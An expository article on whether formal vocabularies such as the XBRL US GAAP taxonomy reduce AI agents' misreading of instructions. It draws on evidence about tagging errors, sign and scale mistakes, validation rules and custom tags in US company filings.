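# Do formal domain ontologies reduce misinterpretation of instructions by AI agents? Evidence from financial reporting

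## Formal vocabularies, XBRL and what it means to misread an instruction

A formal domain ontology is a machine-readable set of defined terms for one field, with stated relations and constraints among them. AI agents are systems that carry out instructions over several steps by using tools such as databases or payment systems. Many designers propose binding their agents to an ontology, which means requiring an agent to express what it reads or does in the ontology's terms. They hope that an instruction will then have only one reading. They want to prevent misreading, which means acting on or reporting a meaning that the writer of the instruction or figure did not intend.

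Financial reporting has tried something close to this at scale. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, began requiring companies to attach machine-readable tags to the figures in their accounts. The tags follow a standard called Extensible Business Reporting Language (XBRL), and companies take them where they can from an official list, the US GAAP taxonomy. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the US GAAP accounting rules, also maintains the list. *FINTAGGING* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests language models on tagging, reports that XBRL is now used in 65 countries. The US filings are public, so anyone can see which tags companies chose.

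### One instruction, several concepts

If a manager asks an agent to "report what the company owes its lenders", several concepts in the US GAAP taxonomy fit the request, though few people would find it unclear. A concept, or tag, is a defined term that a company attaches to a figure to show what the figure measures.

LongTermDebt is an obvious candidate. Its official definition, as the bank Huntington reproduces it in its accounts, covers long-term debt after deducting unamortized premium or discount and debt issuance costs, and excludes lease obligations. LongTermDebtNoncurrent is narrower. Its definition, as the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs reproduces it, excludes debt due within one year or the company's normal operating cycle, whichever is longer. DebtCurrent covers debt classified as current, meaning the part due within that period. DebtAndCapitalLeaseObligations, which appears in the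 accounts of Qurate Retail, covers all short-term borrowings, all long-term debt and capital leases.

The differences are easier to see with an invented company. It has bonds outstanding with a book value of $850 million, of which $50 million falls due within the year. It also has a $100 million short-term bank loan and $150 million in noncurrent capital leases.

| Concept | What it takes in here | Value ($ million, invented) |
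|---|---|---|
| LongTermDebt | all the bonds | 850 |
| LongTermDebtNoncurrent | bonds due after one year | 800 |
| DebtCurrent | the bank loan and the bonds due within the year | 150 |
| DebtAndCapitalLeaseObligations | bonds, bank loan and leases | 1,100 |

The manager probably means the bonds plus the bank loan, which total $950 million, and none of the four concepts gives that figure. An agent that chooses LongTermDebt will report $850 million, which is correct in the accounts but $100 million less than the manager probably wants. Even $950 million is open to dispute, because the definitions concern book value. If the company sold its bonds at a discount, it will eventually have to repay more than the tagged amount.

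Definitions also change while names stay the same. The Cleveland-Cliffs definition of noncurrent long-term debt gives examples (notes, bonds, mortgage loans, commercial paper) and excludes "capital lease obligations". A newer definition, in the accounts of the building-materials company James Hardie, drops the examples and the word "capital". Someone who learned the term from the older definition would need to check whether the change matters for a particular company.

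### From a list of words to an ontology

The simplest formal vocabulary is a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of permitted terms. It can handle synonyms by placing one company's "borrowings" and another's "loans payable" under the same entry. In XBRL, a taxonomy is the official list of concepts with their definitions and relations. The SEC's *XBRL Glossary of Terms* (2024) describes it as an electronic dictionary, though one that comes with files of relationships between the entries.

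The usual source for the term "ontology" is *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993), which defines it as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization". A conceptualization is the set of objects and relationships that somebody presumes to exist in an area of interest. To specify it, the designer lists names and gives each one a text that tells people what it denotes and formal axioms that restrict its use. In an engineering example from the paper, an axiom in predicate logic allows the relation "connects" to hold between two things only if both are components and neither is part of the other.

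A program can reject the statement "the engine connects to the piston" if it also has the statement that the piston is part of the engine. Gruber compares this with type declarations in programming, where a compiler rejects code that passes text to a function that takes a number.

Formality adds types, relations and constraints that a machine can check, but the machine checks only the axioms. Ontolingua, the software that the paper describes, passes the human-readable text through unparsed. Similarly, in the debt example, a program can verify that LongTermDebt has a monetary value and a date. But "Excludes lease obligation" is prose, so a company that wrongly adds its leases to the figure will still pass every test of type and format.

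In Gruber's account, an agent "commits" to a shared ontology if its observable actions are logically consistent with it, regardless of the agent's internal workings. This commitment guarantees consistency but not completeness, so agents will not contradict the definitions but may be unable to answer a given question. A footnote adds that the programmers are really the ones who commit to using the terms consistently. Gruber leaves open how groups of people come to agree on the concepts and how anyone can define a term apart from its context of use, and he calls the usefulness of common ontologies for sharing knowledge a hypothesis.

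The US GAAP taxonomy falls between a controlled vocabulary and a full ontology. It has data types, additive relations between concepts and rules about which categories may subdivide a figure, but little like the general logical axioms above. FASB has been adding structure. Its 2026 package includes a separate taxonomy of "meta model relationships", meant to help preparers pick the proper element (FASB, 2025). The SEC has since accepted the package (XBRL International, *SEC accepts FASB’s 2026 taxonomies*, 2026).

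Wang and colleagues counted 17,688 concepts in the version of the list they used, with filings from February 2023 to February 2025. FASB revises the list every year, so the current number will be somewhat different. Companies use the list very unevenly. The researchers extracted about 261,000 tagged numbers from 142 annual reports and found 3,953 distinct concepts among them, less than a quarter of the list.

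### The parts of one fact

In XBRL a fact is a reported value together with its concept, company, period and unit. The invented company's bonds would look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Concept | LongTermDebt |
| Company | Example Corporation |
| Period | 31 December 2025 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Value | 850,000,000 |
| Decimals | −6, meaning rounded to the nearest million |

The concept determines some of these parts. Each concept has a period type, either an instant or a duration. LongTermDebt takes a single date because debt is measured at a moment, whereas revenue accumulates over a quarter or a year. Each concept also has a data type, which is monetary for debt.

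An XBRL value must be written in full. According to the SEC glossary, XBRL does not support scaling, although filing software commonly does. If a printed table headed "in millions" shows 850, the preparer or the software must convert it to 850,000,000. A mistake here produces a scale error, a value off by a power of ten. The decimals entry concerns only rounding and does not scale the value.

The sign depends on an attribute named balance, which marks a monetary concept as a debit or a credit, following normal bookkeeping. LongTermDebt is a credit, so a positive number already means the company owes money. A preparer who enters −850,000,000, perhaps because an internal spreadsheet shows liabilities as negatives, in effect states that the lenders owe the company. Balance also determines whether a part is added to or subtracted from its total in a calculation relation, where each part has a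 weight of +1 or −1. Gross profit is a credit, so revenue, also a credit, has weight +1, and the cost of sales, a debit, has weight −1. A program can use these weights to check whether the parts add up to the reported total.

A fact may also have categories attached, such as a country or a business unit. If it has none, the fact applies to the whole company. A reader who overlooks a category can mistake one division's debt for the whole company's.

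*AI Needs Structure, and Structure Needs AI* (2026), by XBRL US, the consortium that promotes the standard in the United States, argues for giving XBRL data to AI systems. A model reading an ordinary document has to infer what a number means from row and column headings, while a tagged number comes with its definition, its period and often a reference to the accounting rule. The consortium calls this a "semantic layer" and tested it by having Claude, Anthropic's language model, compare the margins of the four largest grocery chains over three years, once from XBRL data and once from documents. The XBRL run used 11,801 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and the document run used 20,912.

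Both runs produced identical underlying figures, so the test is evidence about cost but does not support the further claim that the structured data made the answer more trustworthy. However, in the document version Claude could not get through the long annual reports and switched to earnings releases, which are unaudited. The numbers matched in this case, but XBRL US points out that they do not always. A single comparison from an advocate of the standard cannot show how often relying on earnings releases would matter.

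### Where meaning can be lost

Between the manager's words and the number on the manager's desk there are at least five points where the meaning can change.

- Choosing the term. The right concept exists and somebody picks another. XBRL US's *Use of Noncurrent Assets* (2023) documents a case in which the name itself misled people. The concept is for long-lived assets in a breakdown by geography, and a number of companies used it for the noncurrent assets on their balance sheet.
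- A loose definition. Two careful people can read the same text differently. The definition of LongTermDebt does not mention the part due within the year, and a reader has to work out that it belongs there by comparing the concept with its noncurrent neighbour.
- A missing term. Companies may create a custom tag when the taxonomy has no appropriate concept, at a possible cost in comparability, which the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* analysis of custom tags acknowledges. An agent without that freedom must take the nearest term or stop.
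- Translation to another vocabulary. If a mapping (a stated correspondence between terms in two vocabularies) equates LongTermDebt with a foreign concept that includes short-term loans, the meaning changes while every digit stays the same.
- Use by the reader. The concept and the figure may both be right, and the manager may still take book value for the cash needed to pay everybody off.

A vocabulary can help a great deal at one of these points and do nothing at the next, which is why the total matters more than any single rate. Some invented percentages show how a total builds up. Say that an agent with no fixed vocabulary picks the wrong meaning for a term in 10 percent of tasks and gets the unit or scale wrong in 8 percent. If the errors are independent and either one spoils the answer, the share of wrong answers is

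1 − 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.172, or 17.2 percent.

Now bind the agent to a taxonomy. Every value comes with its unit, so unit errors fall to 0.1 percent. The choice of term is no easier than before and stays at 10 percent. In 2 percent of tasks the taxonomy has no suitable term, which is a new way to fail. The share becomes

1 − 0.90 × 0.999 × 0.98 ≈ 0.119, or about 11.9 percent.

Almost all the unit errors are gone, but most of the wrong answers remain because most of them came from the choice of term. With these figures, the gain disappears if suitable terms are missing in 7.9 percent of tasks instead of 2, or if the long list confuses the agent and wrong choices rise from 10 to about 15.4 percent. The calculation treats errors in term and scale as independent, but an agent that skips a table's heading may get both wrong. Real error rates vary with the company, the concept and the model.

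### Three candidate answers, and the value of tagging as evidence

Three possibilities need testing. The vocabulary may reduce misreading, so that fewer results are wrong once errors at every step are counted, as in the invented case. It may only change the kind of misreading, with wrong or ill-fitting terms replacing wrong units in roughly equal number. Or it may move misreading to a step where errors are easier to detect, which could make it worth having even if the total stayed the same. A study that counted only unit errors would show an improvement under all three.

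The last possibility requires counting silent errors separately from those the manager can see. Suppose the bound agent in the invented case stops and asks whenever it finds no suitable term. The 11.9 percent then splits into 2 percent of tasks in which the manager learns of the problem at once and about 9.9 percent in which the manager receives a wrong answer that looks right. Formal terms can also make some of those silent errors visible. XBRL US first had to notice the misuse of the geographic concept, but its data quality committee could then write a validation rule, an automatic test that software applies to any filing. The rule took effect in September 2023. With ordinary documents, someone would have had to reread each report.

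Tagging a figure differs from following an instruction. A preparer knows where the figure came from and looks for the concept that describes it, whereas an agent has to work out what somebody else's words mean. Still, a bound agent starts with a similar task, because it has to match a phrase in ordinary business English to one of some 17,000 concepts before it can fetch anything. Evidence about loose definitions and missing terms should carry over best to instructions, since those faults are in the vocabulary whoever uses it. How often preparers choose the wrong concept is a rougher guide to how often agents will. A preparer has the ledger, colleagues to consult and often last year's filing to copy, while an agent may have only one sentence, although it can ask the manager what the sentence meant.

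The purpose of a request is harder to represent. The same manager might use identical words to request the debt figure for a loan agreement that counts leases as debt or for a press release that does not. An XBRL concept describes a quantity and cannot record why someone wants it.

Instructions also specify actions. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) observes that a conventional ontology specifies what exists in a domain but not necessarily what an agent may do there. The system it presents pairs a schema of concepts with a set of permitted functions, and the agent can reach the data only through those two. The taxonomy for company accounts has no equivalent functions. Its LongTermDebt tag identifies an amount but doesn't indicate whether to report, refinance or pay it. A mistaken action can also be harder to undo than a wrong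 tag, which a company can correct in an amended filing. An agent that has paid the wrong lender may not get the money back.

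## Tagging errors in United States company filings

Accountants tag a company's accounts themselves or hire printers and software firms whose specialists do it. Both groups usually know what each figure means, so their errors mainly show what goes wrong afterward, when they choose the term and enter the value.

### The first filings

Before the SEC made tagging compulsory, it ran a voluntary program, which Bartley, Chen and Taylor studied in *A comparison of XBRL filings to corporate 10-Ks* (2011). They took the first 22 US companies to submit a reasonably complete annual report in XBRL in 2006 and compared each report with the official version, the Form 10-K, noting differences in amounts, signs, labels and classification. In 2008 they repeated the comparison for the 11 companies that had filed every year in between. Errors fell over time, but in *Avoiding Common Errors of XBRL Implementation*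 (Journal of Accountancy, 2010), they reported that almost all the companies had made significant errors, of a kind that the SEC would not accept in compulsory filings.

Some tagging errors were crude. In one report, extra zeros turned millions into billions, according to *Accuracy Essential to XBRL Financial Filing Program*, NC State's announcement of the study. The researchers considered wrong concepts among the most serious errors. Preparers could choose from more than 50 concepts for interest income and more than 20 for cash and cash equivalents, and a reader might discover a bad choice only by comparing it with the original accounts. Companies also used their first filing as a template for later ones, so a bad choice could recur every year. The study covered only 22 volunteers using early software, which is too few to give a reliable error rate.

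In *Does it add up?*, Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues (2010) examined the first compulsory filings, which came from about 400 large companies. They tested whether the figures linked in each calculation added up to the reported total, and found mismatches in a quarter of the filings. The main cause was the way preparers handled debits and credits. The test covered only figures that belong to a sum, so the share of filings with any kind of error was probably higher.

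In a larger count, XBRL US ran an automated checker on the roughly 3,400 filings companies had submitted by late September 2010. It found 18,695 errors among more than 1.6 million facts, a little over 1 percent. The checker could detect many kinds of tagging errors, but not all.

Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng (2013), in *XBRL mandate*, found that companies made fewer of these errors per filing as they gained experience. But experience helps mainly when somebody notices the error. A company that copies a wrong concept from last year's filing repeats the error without learning from it.

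### How a correct figure gets the wrong sign

A minus sign or brackets around a figure on a printed income statement usually mean that the figure reduces the total below it. In XBRL, the concept's definition determines the sign, wherever the figure appears. For example, if a company has a profit before tax of $120 million, tax of $30 million and a profit after tax of $90 million, its income statement may show the tax in brackets, but the XBRL value for income tax expense should be positive.

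1. The printed statement shows 120, then (30) for tax, then 90.
2. The preparer picks the right concept, IncomeTaxExpenseBenefit. A positive value there means that tax cost the company money, and a negative value means a tax benefit.
3. The preparer, or the software, copies the figure from the page as −30,000,000.
4. The filing now reports that the company gained $30 million from tax.
5. A program that works out profit after tax subtracts the expense and gets 120 − (−30) = 150, while the tagged profit is 90.

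The gap is 60 million, twice the tax, because the program added the tax instead of subtracting it. The tax should be stored as +30,000,000. XBRL has a "negating" feature that displays the value in brackets on the page while keeping the stored value positive. An agent that follows the taxonomy perfectly will still report a tax benefit if it fetches the tax figure from the faulty filing.

SEC staff have explained the convention repeatedly. In a notice quoted in XBRL International's *More SEC insights on tagging errors* (2022), they say, for example, that preparers should enter accumulated depreciation as a positive value, although it offsets the value of property on the page. Some items, such as changes in working capital on a cash flow statement, are harder because they have no natural debit or credit balance, so the preparer has to get the direction from the wording of the definition.

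European companies make the same mistake with a different taxonomy. Listed companies in Europe tag their accounts under the European Single Electronic Format (ESEF), and Ramanan (2021), in *ESEF Errors and Common Pitfalls*, describes incorrect signs as a common problem in an analysis of hundreds of reports. In one cash flow statement, interest paid appeared as a negative number because it reduced operating cash flow. The company also tagged it as negative, which meant it reported paying a negative amount of interest. The European taxonomy includes rules that warn about unexpected signs. Such a rule can easily catch this error in interest paid, but it can't catch a wrong sign on profit or loss, which can be either positive or negative. It also wouldn't catch the error in the invented tax figure, because companies sometimes have a tax benefit. In such cases, the only automatic check is whether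 the figures add up, and a figure in a footnote may not be part of any sum.

SEC staff reported in 2011 that the most common error was entering positive values as negative, according to Cooley's *Staff Technical Observations on Review of XBRL Financial Statements*. The data company Calcbench reported sign errors in about half of filings and scale errors in 8 to 12 percent (*Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors*).

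### Public float and the missing zeros

Public float is the market value of the shares not held by insiders or other affiliates. Under the SEC's definition, which XBRL US (2025) reproduces, a company calculates it at the end of its second fiscal quarter and prints it on the cover of the annual report. If there are 13 million such shares at $6 each, the float is $78 million. A preparer who works in millions and enters 78 instead of 78,000,000 understates the float by a factor of a million.

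*SEC Staff* (2025), a lawyers' website's excerpt from a 2025 SEC staff notice, describes a company whose public float was $78 million on the printed page and $78 in the XBRL data. The staff had already warned about this field in *Scaling Errors in Public Float* (2019), which describes a company that printed $800 million and tagged $8 billion. Missing the words "in thousands" cannot cause a tenfold error, so somebody probably typed an extra zero. If a manager asked for companies with a float under $10 million, an agent using the XBRL data would list the $78 million company by mistake, even though the instruction was clear.

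XBRL US's *Scaling Error in EntityPublicFloat* (2025) describes a validation rule for this field that took effect in December 2025. The rule flags values below $1 million or above $10 trillion for ordinary companies, and below $1,000 or above $250 million for small business filers. It also sets a limit of $2.5 billion for ordinary filers whose revenue suggests a smaller company, and makes an exception for small companies whose float is unusually large for their revenue. The lower limits would catch the $78 filing. The table applies the limits to four invented mistakes.

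| Type of company | True float | Value in the filing | Words missed | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $5 billion | $5,000 | "in millions" | Yes |
| Ordinary | $5 billion | $5,000,000 | "in thousands" | No |
| Small | $40 million | $40 | "in millions" | Yes |
| Small | $40 million | $40,000 | "in thousands" | No |

The rule misses both thousandfold errors. Tighter limits would catch more such errors but also flag companies whose shares really are worth very little. Checking against the printed cover page would be a better test, and people can do this at a glance if they think to look.

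### One percent of facts, a third of filings

XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble* reports that around 2020 the Data Quality Committee, which XBRL US created to write such rules, found at least one error in 34 percent of the most recent SEC filings. Much of the difference between 34 percent and 1 percent comes from what each figure counts, since a filing with 3,000 correct facts and one wrong one is included in the 34 percent.

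Pfizer's annual report of February 2018 contained 3,622 facts, by the count of XBRL US (2019). Suppose that only one fact in 10,000 is wrong and that errors are independent. The chance that a report of this size has at least one error is

1 − 0.9999^3622 ≈ 0.30, or 30 percent.

A third of filings can therefore contain an error even when nearly all facts are right. However, the two published figures are inconsistent under this simple formula. Filings from 2009 and 2010 averaged about 470 facts each, and the 18,695 errors in 3,400 filings average 5.5 per filing. If those errors had fallen at random, more than 99 percent of the filings would have had at least one.

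The figures differ partly because they come from different years and different sets of rules, and probably also because errors cluster. If 34 percent of the early filings had contained all the errors, those filings would have averaged about 16 errors each. That is quite possible, since a preparer who misunderstands the sign of one concept will repeat the mistake for every year in the table and perhaps for similar concepts.

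The more useful measure depends on the task. For a user who needs one number, it is the error rate per fact. An agent that compares twenty figures from different companies, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong, has a 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 percent chance of using at least one wrong figure. Even the rate per fact is rough, because many rules apply to only some facts. The committee has discussed counting the filings that pass each rule as well as those that fail, which would let it calculate the failure rate among the filings each rule applies to.

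### The Data Quality Committee's rules

XBRL US launched the committee in 2015 with money from filing agents and software companies. Its members include investors, accountants, academics and data companies, and any company can run its rules for free before filing. According to XBRL US, companies already checked whether a file follows the XBRL specification and whether EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, will accept it. The committee's rules check the file's contents. One compares total assets with the total of liabilities and equity. Another, listed in XBRL US's error charts, flags any percentage with a value above 10. XBRL stores 25 percent as 0.25, so the rule catches a preparer who types 25 but misses one who types 5 for 5 percent.

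The committee also has to avoid false alarms. XBRL US's *Negative Values With No Dimensions* (2016) describes a rule that checks for negative values in a list of concepts that should not have them, but skips any fact with a category attached. For example, a company's total revenue should be positive, but a category that removes sales between its own divisions can correctly be negative. The exemption prevents false alarms, but it also causes the rule to miss real sign errors in categorized figures.

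The first rules, which took effect in January 2016, covered wrong negative values, improper relationships between values and incorrect dates. XBRL US's *Success Builds Momentum to Enact Additional Rules and Improve Element Selection Process* (2016) reports that errors in the data these rules covered fell by 64 percent between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016. Errors fell by 70 percent among the largest companies and by 60 percent among smaller ones.

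There was no comparison group, and the organization that wrote the rules also counted the errors. But the timing supports the organization's explanation. Filings with wrong negative values were increasing until the second quarter of 2015 and began to fall in the third, when the committee released its draft rules for public review. The count cannot show whether errors outside the rules also fell. As of late 2019, sign errors had not changed significantly since the third quarter of 2018. XBRL US said that some companies were still not running the checks, because otherwise the count should have dropped to zero.

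The SEC gradually took over some of the checking. In October 2018 EDGAR began to display warnings, which don't prevent a company from filing. Its test for wrong negative values covered only three US GAAP concepts, while the committee's rules covered hundreds. FASB then began to put the committee's rules into an official rules taxonomy, which the SEC accepted in 2021. According to XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2025), the taxonomy contained 60 of the committee's rules by 2025, and errors declined for the rules that FASB had added.

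The SEC now goes further for one narrow kind of data, filing fees. Since March 16, 2026, EDGAR has generally suspended filings with incorrect or incomplete fee data instead of issuing a warning (Federal Register, 2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Remember to Double-Check Filing Fee Exhibits* (2026) explains that this applies to forms on which companies owe a fee, such as the S-1 for registering new securities, and that it followed a long phase-in. The SEC sets the fee rate, so a program can redo the calculation. The change does not cover the figures in a company's accounts, few of which the regulator can calculate for itself.

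XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2024) gives detailed error counts for the first half of 2024. These five rules found the most errors.

| Subject of the rule | Errors |
|---|---|
| Custom tags for basic and diluted earnings per share | 3,257 |
| Inappropriate presentation of cash flows | 2,542 |
| Calculation relationships that suggest a wrong concept | 2,213 |
| Concepts for the transition to a new accounting standard, used incorrectly | 1,295 |
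| Calculations in the main financial statements | 1,276 |

The five most frequently broken rules account for 10,583 errors. The committee puts this at over 35 percent of the total, so the total was at most about 30,200. Errors were still decreasing from year to year. The same five rules were also broken most often in 2024 as a whole. The committee has continued to add rules, and a new version with eight more checks for US GAAP filers opened for comment on December 1, 2026.

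The most frequent error involves companies that print one number for both basic and diluted earnings per share because the two are equal. Basic earnings per share divides profit by the shares that exist, while the diluted figure also counts shares that options and similar rights could create. A single printed number is clear to people but can cause trouble in a formal vocabulary. Cooley PubCo (2024) explains that the SEC wants the number tagged twice, because with a single tag either the basic or the diluted figure is missing from the data. Many companies seem to have created one combined tag instead, which reasonably describes the printed line.

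It is uncertain how much harm these errors do. Foshag (2025), in *The Capital Market Effects of Machine-Readable Data Errors*, compared annual reports with and without errors under the committee's rules and found no evidence that errors made stock prices respond less efficiently to information or widened the gap between what different investors knew. Foshag attributes this mostly to rule errors being only weakly linked to material loss of precision in the accounting information investors value, and less to investors making little use of the data. This is somewhat reassuring about the average flagged error, but it does not cover errors that no rule detects, and an agent that looks up a single fact can still be misled if that fact is wrong.

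### A plausible concept with a consistent value

Suppose an oil company has $40 million of petroleum in storage and tags it as finished goods inventory. It should have used the taxonomy's narrower concept for petroleum inventory. Bartley and colleagues mention this pair as an example of choosing too broad a concept. Both concepts take a monetary value at a single date, and both are normally positive. The $40 million is correct and adds up to the right total for inventory. The filing therefore passes every check of type, sign, scale and arithmetic, but an agent looking for companies with petroleum in storage will not find this one.

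Some wrong concepts can be detected. The third rule in the table, for instance, flags odd calculation relationships because they often mean that a company has picked the wrong concept. Ramanan describes a European company that tagged a negative figure as dividends received from certain investments. A sign warning led to a review, which showed that the figure was an outflow that belonged under net cash flow from investing activities. If the investments had brought in more cash than they used that year, the figure would have been positive and would not have triggered the warning.

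The SEC's reminders have also shifted towards the choice of terms. *Office of Data Standards and Innovation Staff Observations, Guidance, and Trends* (2024), which SEC staff keep up to date, lists six data quality reminders from 2016 to April 2018. Going by their titles, five concern scale, negative values, or the dates and other context of a fact. The four from 2026 deal with particular areas of accounting, and two of their titles mention "inappropriate" elements or categories. The SEC chooses what to write about, so the list does not measure how common each error is, but it suggests that SEC staff now spend more effort on problems that take accounting knowledge to recognize.

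### Ambiguous terms or careless filers

Charles Hoffman, an accountant who helped to create XBRL, argues in *Understanding Primary Cause of Errors in Public Company SEC XBRL-based Filings* that most errors are symptoms of inconsistent terms and definitions in the taxonomy, which leave the intended use unclear. Hoffman's evidence is a test of how Fortune 100 companies tagged a few routine text disclosures, such as the nature of the business and the policy for recognizing revenue. Only 53 of the 100 did everything as Hoffman expected. The taxonomy used several names for what Hoffman considers one thing, and a single concept covered four disclosures that also had their own concepts. The truck maker PACCAR created its own tag for a description of its business although an official one fitted, and Hoffman's software then misread the filing.

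A weakness of the test is that "correct" meant agreement with Hoffman's reading of the taxonomy. Some of the 47 other companies may have had another defensible reading, although that would support the complaint about ambiguity. Text disclosures are also easier than figures to divide up in different ways.

XBRL US partly agrees with Hoffman. In 2019, it attributed the errors to a complex taxonomy that allows several ways to tag the same data, companies' freedom to create custom tags, and a lack of concrete guidance.

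But ambiguity cannot explain a reported public float of $78. Nor can it explain a balance sheet that does not balance, since nobody disputes that assets must equal liabilities plus equity. *Assault on Poor Financial Hygiene in XBRL-based Financial Statements* (2024) reports 53 such filings in 2013 and 10 among the 5,716 annual reports for fiscal 2018, all of which Hoffman confirmed by hand. An article from Financial Executives International describes similar lapses in basic cover-page information, such as a wrong fiscal year end, as easy to detect and prevent. It puts the share of filings with such problems at about 2 percent, down from nearly 5 percent a few years before. Some companies may not know about their errors. Whitehouse (2015) quotes a co-founder of Calcbench as saying that many filers don't appear to realize they have a problem with scale.

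Software and service providers also affect tagging errors. *Enterprise Resource Planning Systems and XBRL Reporting Quality* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2021) found fewer filing errors at companies where more branches used integrated accounting systems. These companies may also be better run in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. The evidence is more direct for the cash flow errors in the table, most of which XBRL US traced to one service provider. A single faulty procedure can cause errors in the filings of many companies, even when their own accountants understand the accounts.

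Hoffman's explanation therefore works better for the choice of concept than for signs, scale and dates, where the right answer is usually clear but somebody failed to enter it. Signs are a partial exception, because the taxonomy's convention is definite but differs from the one on the page. More checking should help with these errors, but it helps less when specialists have not settled which term is right. XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee June 18, 2025 Meeting Notes* (2025) record that the committee postponed a rule about which categories companies may use to show where an item sits on the balance sheet while it waited for guidance from FASB. By October, FASB had asked the committee to remove the rule, according to XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee October 15, 2025 Meeting Notes* (2025).

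## Tags that companies invent for themselves

Sometimes the taxonomy has no right term. XBRL International's *Modelling base taxonomy for ESD*, a draft guide for taxonomy writers, covers entity-specific disclosures (ESD), which are items that only one company or a few report. It gives the example of a company that received €15 million in interest and listed it under financing activities in its cash flow statement. The taxonomy in the example may have concepts for interest received from operating and investing activities, but it has none for financing.

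The company could use the operating concept, which correctly identifies the money as interest but puts it in the wrong part of the statement. It could use the official concept for net cash flow from financing, but it already reports a total of −€102 million under that concept, so the filing would contain two conflicting values. Or it could create a custom tag, also called an extension, for interest received as a financing activity. This would be accurate, but a program that searches for official concepts would not find it.

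If a company reports a figure under a standard tag that doesn't quite fit, programs can find and compare the figure, but the tag gives it a slightly wrong meaning. Inventing a tag keeps the meaning but makes the figure harder to find.

### When a company may create a tag

An SEC rule, 17 CFR 232.405, requires a company to create a new tag "if and only if an appropriate tag does not exist" in the official list (eCFR, *Interactive Data File submissions*). The rule therefore prohibits creating a tag when an appropriate one exists, and also prohibits using an official tag that doesn't fit.

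A tag is appropriate only if its standard definition, label and other attributes match the information. But if only the label is wrong, the company keeps the official tag and changes the wording that readers see. In an example from the SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* (2014), a company that reports "gross margin" should use the official concept for gross profit, which has the same definition.

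Deciding whether a definition "matches" takes judgement, because it can be a little too wide or too narrow. The SEC's filing manual, quoted in Certent's *Common EFM References*, tells preparers to use the narrowest definition that is consistent with the facts. It also notes that the words depreciation, amortization, impairment and depletion can form eleven combinations of two or more, and that a taxonomy might not include them all. Six words could form 57 such combinations.

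Suppose a mining company has no amortization and reports depreciation and depletion (the using up of a mineral deposit) as one figure, but the nearest official concept also includes amortization. One accountant might use that concept because the missing part is zero, while another might create a new tag because the definition describes something else. XBRL US's Data Quality Committee advises that immaterial amounts should have minimal effect on the choice. This would settle many small mismatches, but somebody still has to decide which amounts are material.

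A company can also invent just a category and attach it to an official concept. In May 2026, the SEC's *Common Noninterest Income Tagging Errors* criticized banks that had created custom concepts for certain kinds of fee income. SEC staff wanted them to use an official concept for revenue from customers and add a custom category. That way, a program that doesn't recognize a bank's category for, say, wealth management fees can still identify the figure as revenue.

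The SEC encourages companies to write a detailed definition when they create a concept, but does not require one. An official vocabulary that allows extensions can therefore contain terms explained only by a label.

### Needless tags and real gaps

*Flex or Break?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2011) compared the tags that early filers invented with the official taxonomy, using a subset of the XBRL filings that the SEC received between April 2009 and June 2010. Its abstract gives these main groups of custom tags:

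| What the custom tag did | Share of custom tags |
|---|---|
| Duplicated the meaning of an official concept | 40% |
| Combined official concepts or split them up | 21% |
| Introduced a new concept, often a variant of an official one | 30% |

In the largest group, the vocabulary already had the right term and the preparer either missed it or thought it didn't fit, so adding concepts would not have helped. The 21 percent are easier for a program to handle, provided the company states how its tag relates to the official ones. For example, if a company reports marketing and research as one expense, a program can compare that figure with the sum of another company's separate figures for each. Only the new concepts filled clear gaps in the vocabulary, and many of those were close to existing ones.

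The first phase of the SEC's program covered only companies with a public float above $5 billion. They could afford good advice, but nobody had much experience yet, so the 40 percent figure may not apply to later filings. Deciding whether two definitions are equivalent also takes judgement, and some companies may have seen a difference that the researchers considered unimportant.

In 2013, SEC staff found that larger companies used custom tags better than smaller ones did, even when they had many. These larger companies generally copied the wording of a similar official definition and changed it to show a material difference, so they had evidently looked at the official concept before rejecting it. The staff found systematic evidence that smaller companies used custom tags when an official one was available.

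### How often companies use custom tags

A company's custom tag rate is the share of its line-item tags that it created itself. The SEC publishes average rates for groups of companies, defined mainly by size. Large accelerated filers have a public float of at least $700 million, while accelerated and non-accelerated filers are generally smaller. The smaller reporting company group overlaps with the others. The rates below come from the SEC's analyses of annual reports.

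| Type of filer | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large accelerated | 18% | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| Accelerated | 18% | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Non-accelerated | 21% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Smaller reporting companies | 16% | 16% | 17% | 19% |

In 2021 rates fell for every group except smaller reporting companies. They were stable in 2022 and fell again in 2023, except among accelerated filers. In 2024 they fell for every group except large accelerated filers. XBRL US (2025) puts the average for all companies at 18 percent in 2023 and 17 percent in 2024, with both accelerated groups at 16 percent. The average was 20 percent in 2014, so ten years of experience and official reminders seem to have made only a modest difference.

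The comparison over time is rough because the SEC changed what it counted. Its analyses up to 2020 left out text-related tags, but the later ones do not list that exclusion, so the 17 percent figures for 2019 and 2024 are different measures. The rise in 2020 came before this change, and the SEC does not explain it. The 2019 analysis refers to 2,716 surveyed filers and the 2020 analysis to 5,658, so a different mix of companies may partly explain the rise. The series by type of filer may end, since the SEC has proposed reducing the main categories to two, according to XBRL US (2026).

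The rates also exclude custom categories, so a bank that follows the SEC's advice on fee income will lower its custom tag rate even though it still invents a term.

Companies create many of their custom tags for the notes to the accounts. In the main financial statements alone, the custom tag rate for US GAAP companies was 11 percent in 2011 and 9 percent in 2017, according to SEC's *IFRS* (2024). The same analysis covers foreign companies that file with the SEC under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules used in much of the world outside the United States. In 2019, their rate was 19 percent for the statements alone and 42 percent with the notes included. In 2021, the rates were 21 percent and again 42 percent, and both held steady through 2023.

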